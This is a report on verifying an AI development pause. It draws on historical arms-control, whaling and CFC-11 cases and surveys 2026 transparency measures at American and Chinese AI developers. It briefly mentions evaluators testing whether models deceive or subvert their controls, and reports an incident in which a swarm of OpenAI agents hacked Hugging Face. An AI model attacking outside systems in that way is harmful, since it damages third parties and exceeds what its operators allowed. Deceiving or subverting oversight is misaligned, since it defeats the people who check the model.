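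Iraqi officials could read about American intentions in speeches and in a 1998 law that made removing Saddam Hussein official policy. The United States could photograph Iraqi buildings but had few reliable informants inside them. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. They found some banned missiles, which Iraq began to destroy, but no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. American investigators then searched the country and found no stockpiles.

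The 2003 invasion of Iraq appears to be the kind of mistaken preventive war that Debs and Monteiro's model describes. Iraq had falsely denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, so outsiders had good reason to give little weight to another denial in 2002.

Iraq's opacity made the war much easier to justify and may have been necessary for it, but it was not sufficient. France, Germany and Russia faced much the same uncertainty and wanted the inspections to continue. The attacks of September 2001 had made American leaders far less willing to accept a small risk, and some of them had wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. American and British intelligence agencies also stated their conclusions with more confidence than the evidence allowed. The strongest evidence that other motives mattered is that the inspectors were reducing the uncertainty week by week when the war began,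 so a government that mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had the weapons would have gained by waiting.

Openness came too late, which is worrying for an AI pause. If a state hides things for years and then lets inspectors in, its rival will take the early clean reports as proof that the state has become better at hiding.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, all countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, as the whaling countries reported their catches, but anyone with the right instruments can also measure the gas in the atmosphere.

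In May 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The pattern suggested new production in East Asia. A year later, another group used measurements from South Korea and a Japanese island to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, campaigners and reporters had visited Chinese foam makers, some of whom said openly that they used the gas because it was cheaper.

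The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some offenders and promised a better monitoring network. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and the global total had dropped sharply. None of this required China to admit foreign inspectors to its factories.

China was opaque only in a limited sense here. Private firms did the cheating, and there is little sign that the national government wanted them to succeed. Once the evidence was public, China lost little by enforcing the rules and would have lost a good deal by refusing. This looks like a trust dilemma in which the state was willing to comply but had failed to control its own companies. Better detection is most useful in that situation because it gives a cooperative government the information it needs to act.

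Even with such a revealing gas, around five years passed between the start of the increase and the first public report, far longer than the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's pause. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly and illegal foam gives nobody strategic power. The instruments also could not detect emissions everywhere, and scientists could not locate the source of the rest of the increase.

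### What secrecy gained and openness achieved

| Case | How long concealment lasted | What the opaque side got | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Months of preparation | Almost eight months' start in atmospheric tests | Moscow announced the tests |
| Biological weapons | About 17 years under the convention | Weapons with no confirmed use | An accident, defectors and an admission |
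| Whaling | More than 20 years | Extra whales until stocks collapsed | Soviet scientists released the figures |
| Iraq | No stockpile left to hide by 2003 | Invasion | Investigators searched after the war |
| CFC-11 | About five years | Cheaper foam for some firms | Scientists measured the air |

The opaque side usually gained something, and in two cases it kept the gain for well over a decade, but it did not obtain a lasting advantage over its rivals in any of these cases. This is mildly reassuring at best, because catching one whale illegally does not make the next one easier to catch, whereas a secret advance in AI might speed up further advances.

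The open side's transparency did little to reassure the opaque side. Moscow learned from American candour about testing that many Americans wanted to test, and Soviet officials explained away the closure of American biological laboratories. Observers on Soviet ships and instruments downwind of Chinese factories did change behaviour, because they made the opaque side easier to observe. It also helped that they put few military secrets at risk.

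A state that detected a breach also needed a way to respond. Washington suspected the Soviet biological programme from 1980 but could do little about it, as Iklé would have expected. When the Soviet Union broke the test moratorium, Kennedy responded within days because he had weapons ready to test and the public wanted him to test them.

### The cases nobody knows about

These examples can't show how often concealment succeeds, because undiscovered breaches don't enter the historical record. The full truth about both Soviet whaling and Soviet biological weapons came out around the time the Soviet state collapsed. If it had survived, historians might still believe that one closed country broke the whaling convention only occasionally, and regard the biological programme as an unproven American accusation.

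The missing cases also make exposure look faster than it is. Suppose outsiders discover hidden breaches at a constant rate of 5% a year, so that discovery takes 20 years on average. Twenty years after a group of breaches began, about 37% would still be secret. The rest would have been discovered after only about eight years on average, so a historian who knew only of these would think detection was more than twice as fast as it was.

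The historical record probably leaves out many closed states that kept their promises, as well as the most successful cheats. A closed state that quietly keeps a promise gives historians little to write about, and its rivals may never be sure that it did. If the Soviet Union had not resumed testing in 1961, American officials might still be arguing about whether it had tested underground since 1958.

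### Where AI differs

A nuclear explosion, a dead whale and a molecule of CFC-11 are all easy to identify once found. Large AI training runs are fairly visible too, but Daley notes that the amount of computing that matters changes over time. A better training method can let a run below an agreed limit produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent, and a finished model can gain new abilities if its users let it reason for longer. None of the five agreements had to deal with a limit that weakened every year without anyone breaking it.

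AI rivals would also have less time to respond to a violation. Kennedy expected Soviet scientists to need two or three years to exploit the results of their tests. Daley points out that catching a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. He also notes that an international group of experts spent two decades testing methods that later went into a comprehensive nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI. He doubts that AI rivals would have the same motive for restraint as nuclear powers. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons, but a country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no such reason for restraint.

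In one respect the comparison favours AI, because an open country could probably restart training much faster than Kennedy could restart atmospheric tests. That would make its threat to respond more believable. The United States took almost eight months to resume those tests because it had broken up the organisation that ran them. Thorn and Westervelt note that much of Los Alamos's testing expertise had dispersed within the first year. During an AI pause, companies would still run their existing models for customers, so most of the chips and many of the engineers would stay in place.

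But the open side could lose its lead more quickly through theft. The forum post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb from designs that two spies supplied. They also learned much from the Smyth Report, an account of the bomb project that the United States published five days after it bombed Hiroshima. The post suggests that spies would matter less in AI if progress came mainly from building larger systems, since a stolen idea is of limited use without the computers to exploit it. The enormous data centres built since then support that view of stolen ideas, but it applies less well to a finished model. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after its spies stole the bomb's design, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights would have the working system and would need only enough chips to run it.

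## What can be seen of AI developers in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about American AI companies' current work comes from the companies themselves, and much of it concerns safety tests. Outsiders know less about Chinese companies' current work, but they can often download their finished models.

### What American companies have to disclose

A California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish the safety protocols for their frontier models. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which Anthropic supported to protect start-ups. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for revenue of $65 billion a year in August, far above that threshold. But a developer with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model without having to publish its protocols.

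A safety protocol describes which tests a company will run on a model and what the company will do if the results are bad. Outsiders can use it to judge how careful the company means to be, but a rival can't use it to check whether the company has stopped training.

Anthropic also took on the duties of a listed company in November 2026. Its stock market debut came less than two weeks before it announced that it had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors will now get regular financial reports, but a six-week gap between training runs would hardly show in them.

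### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

The following month, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival would need that kind of information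 to confirm a pause, so it would have to rely on METR.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much information about a developer becomes public. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

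Several of the models support an arrangement like this, in which the conclusions are made public and the methods stay secret. It would probably work better for a pause than it did for METR's question of how much AI speeds up research. METR could report in a sentence that a training run had stopped, without revealing anything about how the run worked. The effect on research speed is harder to judge. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't decide between them without seeing the evidence.

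OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know how far they can rely on its findings.

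These pilots could not confirm that OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down. Apollo Research's team will follow models through training, but its job is to study the models' behavior, and it leaves after four months. Verifying a pause would require evaluators who stay until the pause ends, much as monitoring whaling fleets required observers who stayed on board.

METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI may be more useful than either arrangement alone. If each company promised to hold back, METR could in principle tell each that the other was keeping its word, without passing on any secrets. OpenAI would probably have to widen the scope of METR's work first, and competition law might limit what the companies could promise each other.

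### Amodei's plan and the training delay

Embedded evaluators are the first step of a three-step plan. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei's summary of this step calls for taking the challenges of verifying compliance seriously but gives no method for verifying it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place.

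Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He is not asking anyone to stop. Whether a company has taken adequate time is a matter of judgement, and no one can determine it from satellite pictures.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects decisions about blocking models to be contested whoever makes them, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap also has an advantage if one side is opaque, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can settle whether a model is safe.

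On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

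The public learned of the delay from Amodei, after it had started. In June, by contrast, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Customers notice at once when a product disappears, but they can't tell that a training run hasn't begun. The opening section's example, in which outsiders notice an open company's stop within weeks, therefore looks realistic mainly when the company announces the stop. Rivals then have to take the company's word unless evaluators confirm it.

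Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company loses much less ground than it would by stopping.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

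| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
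| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates use the same model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. They also assume that companies maintain the waiting periods as AI development accelerates. Still, the explanation for why a wait has so little effect is fairly convincing. Researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

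Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time.

The waiting period achieves more than the training delay but is harder to check from outside, because the checker has to know which model Anthropic's researchers are using on a given day. METR's staff might be able to find out, but a rival that depends on public information could not.

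The delay is also a weak signal of good faith, because an untrustworthy company could accept it too. At face value, six weeks is between 12% and 23% of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, while two to three days is less than 2%. In Kydd's model, only an early concession worth at least 40% of what is at stake later convinces a side that starts with 20% trust. If the lead is roughly what is at stake, the delay is too small on either measure.

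### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei proposed his plan. According to Kahn, it paused training for two weeks after a swarm of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the companies' temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions.

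Amodei published his plan on 12 September. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing publicly required little of them, and Anton Leicht remarked on 15 September that the rest of the industry had not yet engaged much with the substance (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). He added that the companies first needed an agreed standard for what counts as pacing, and then a way to evaluate compliance.

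OpenAI's pilot program for embedded evaluators is the clearest response so far. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised to match the employee-level access at Anthropic, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also judges that it falls short of Altman's promise. He was pleased that OpenAI later released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. The data can help outsiders track how fast capabilities are improving, but they don't reveal what OpenAI is training now.

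Within about two months of Anthropic's promise, its closest rival had adopted a weaker version of the same openness. Amodei attributes this kind of imitation to what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This explanation is plausible for companies that compete for the same staff and customers, but it gives less reason to expect imitation in China. Recruits may also care more about other things than about the information a rival needs to verify a pause.

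It is too early to know whether anyone will match Anthropic's training delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written two days after the announcement, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace. Anthropic has only postponed one stage of training, so a rival that continues may still be a reciprocator, willing to stop if Anthropic really did.

### What outsiders can learn about Chinese developers

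Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't do for their strongest ones. Anyone with enough chips can run a published model, measure what it can do and study how it works. But its developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, so these measurements show only the minimum the developer can do.

Chinese developers often describe their methods too. In its December 2024 paper on the V3 model, the company DeepSeek reported that training took 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or about eight weeks. It said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Outsiders learned a good deal about the run, but only after it was over. During a pause, a rival would learn little from the absence of such papers, because a developer keeping its promise would have no new run to describe and one breaking it would be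 very unlikely to publish.

Chip supply limits how much Chinese developers can do. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres, so Huawei's output is a poor guide to their total computing capacity. Even a complete count of the chips would not show what they were used for.

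In September, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The owners of those data centres know how much computing each customer buys. If a crackdown led customers to move their work to China, that source of information would disappear and a later pause would be harder to verify. A government might accept this in order to slow China down.

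Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If it is right, American companies can observe part of their rivals' work on American servers, and Chinese progress would slow when American companies paused, because there would be no stronger models to copy. This fits Gan's model, in which most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

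Satellite images can show the size of a Chinese data centre and its cooling and power equipment, but analysts usually have fewer documents to supplement them than they do for American data centres. Chinese regulators know more because developers must register AI services offered to the public, but foreigners see little of what the regulators collect.

### How American developers look from Beijing

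Unequal visibility looks different for each kind of information.

| What a rival might want to know | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of released models | Anyone can test them | Anyone can test them and often download them |
| Training methods | Mostly secret | Often in published papers |
| Strength of unreleased models | Some evaluators' reports and company announcements | Very little |
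| Whether training has stopped | Announcements, talkative staff and, in principle, evaluators | Announcements, if there are any |
| What leaders intend | Essays, interviews and testimony | Company roadmaps and official statements |

American developers are more transparent about whether training has stopped, which matters most for a pause, but Chinese developers are more open about their methods and finished models. A Chinese official could reasonably complain that China gives its models away while American companies keep their best ones private.

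The cryptographic findings of December 2026 could strengthen that complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This was probably responsible, because publishing the methods could have helped criminals before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But the statement gave Chinese officials no reassurance about American conduct, while showing them that American companies have powerful models that China can't examine and that Washington knows about weaknesses that may affect China's own systems.

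In September, before that statement, Chinese criticism of Amodei's plan was largely about American motives. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If officials in Beijing agree, they will treat a pause by Anthropic as an act of American policy and may wonder what the US government is doing elsewhere.

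Chinese readers had some reason to be suspicious of Anthropic. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes Amodei's prediction that his proposed restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He made the prediction in an essay in which he also asked for China's cooperation. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted in June that the company called for a slowdown or temporary pause only days after it reportedly filed to go public. In November, Amodei wrote that pausing was "infeasible and undesirable".

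The training delay may not reassure them either, since its first purpose is to make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal. Chinese intelligence services would probably see less of Anthropic's work afterwards.

Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. As a signal, a full pause would require a far greater sacrifice than a six-week delay. But Beijing already doubts American motives, so US negotiators would have to explain why the pause was not a trick. Keeping the export controls, as Amodei wants, would make this harder. Scott Singer is more hopeful, and thinks Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of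 catastrophic risk in their own models.

### The White House accord and the hotline

Two agreements of autumn 2026 add some visibility. Under one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies this pledge, which suggests that a company can meet it without giving anyone employee-like access. The accord gives Beijing no information directly, though Chinese officials can read whatever the evaluators publish. They would have to trust American evaluators working with American companies, and those companies can redact some of the evaluators' evidence.

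The other agreement is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei mentions it in a footnote and applauds the White House for setting it up. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But callers share only what they know and choose to report, so neither government would learn from the hotline whether the other was training a new model.

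However, the hotline could be a beginning. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The measures would then be partly ready if the two governments later wanted an agreement.

### How likely a hidden programme is to be found

The chance of finding a secret AI programme depends heavily on its size. The Plan A estimate is that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, but it does not include a monthly detection rate.

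If, as a rough simplification, Nvidia's capacity were the world's total, Huawei's would be about 4% of that in 2026. The bottom of the range is a fortieth of Huawei's capacity, which ordinary counting errors could easily hide. The top is more than a third, so ordinary Chinese customers would have to go without a large share of the domestic supply. In 2027, with Huawei's share at 2%, the top would be 70% of its capacity. A hidden programme that relied on domestic chips would be much easier to detect at the upper end of the range, though smuggled chips and those already in China would make it less conspicuous. The comparison is this report's own.

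The speed of detection also matters. Amodei estimates that America leads by 6 to 12 months, and the low end matches the six-month gap in Gan's main example. In that example, deterring a breakout requires a detection rate of 0.032 a month at first and 0.067 after two years. Outsiders would have more than one source of information, and the detection rates of independent sources add up. The figures below assume, for illustration, that each source alone would expose a breakout at a rate of 0.01 a month.

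| Independent sources | Combined rate per month | Average time to discovery | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 8.3 years | 11% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.2 years | 21% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.1 years | 38% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.4 years | 51% |

Four weak sources would be enough to deter a breakout at the start of Gan's pause but not a year later. Six would be enough for more than 18 months. The six might be satellites, chip sales records, intercepted messages, defectors, auditors and whistleblowers.

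The sources are less independent in a closed state than is assumed in the calculation. For example, a harsh secrecy law would discourage engineers from talking to reporters, auditors and foreign governments. Six sources might then be only as useful as two or three independent ones. An agreement that added even one source outside the state's control could improve detection by more than would be expected from that source's own detection rate.

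### Hardware that could confirm a pause

Monitoring equipment attached to AI chips could be such a source. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo, lists three kinds of claim that it might prove:

- a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones
- the model in use, for example for a company's own research, is one that has passed agreed tests
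- a training run is following agreed code and data

The second kind would suit Anthropic's waiting period, because it concerns which model the company is using internally.

Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. A device records traffic on the network that connects the chips, and a trusted machine repeats some of the declared work to see whether the results match. The inspected side could keep its model weights and customer data private. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 chips. A government-funded team of mock attackers decides how to test the equipment there and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms have a commercial interest in such checks, so the published failures will be more informative than the firms' own optimistic claims.

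The equipment would monitor only the chips it was attached to, so finding undeclared chips would still take intelligence work and whistleblowers. If governments could declare about 99% of the relevant computing power, as Rodriguez and Cox report, only about 1% would be left to find that way. That 1% is within the range of what China might hide.

It is unclear when any of this could be ready. A rack holds a few dozen chips, whereas a frontier data centre can hold hundreds of thousands. The Amodo post sets no delivery dates, and Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The statement also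 said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so the tools may come too late.

Coarse checks will probably be ready before precise ones, which favours simple agreements. To verify a full pause, monitors would mainly have to establish that large clusters weren't training anything. To verify the slowdown that Amodei prefers, they would have to establish what training was under way and whether the company had taken enough care over it. Companies can accept a slowdown more easily than a pause, but an opaque side would find it much harder to prove that it was complying with a slowdown.
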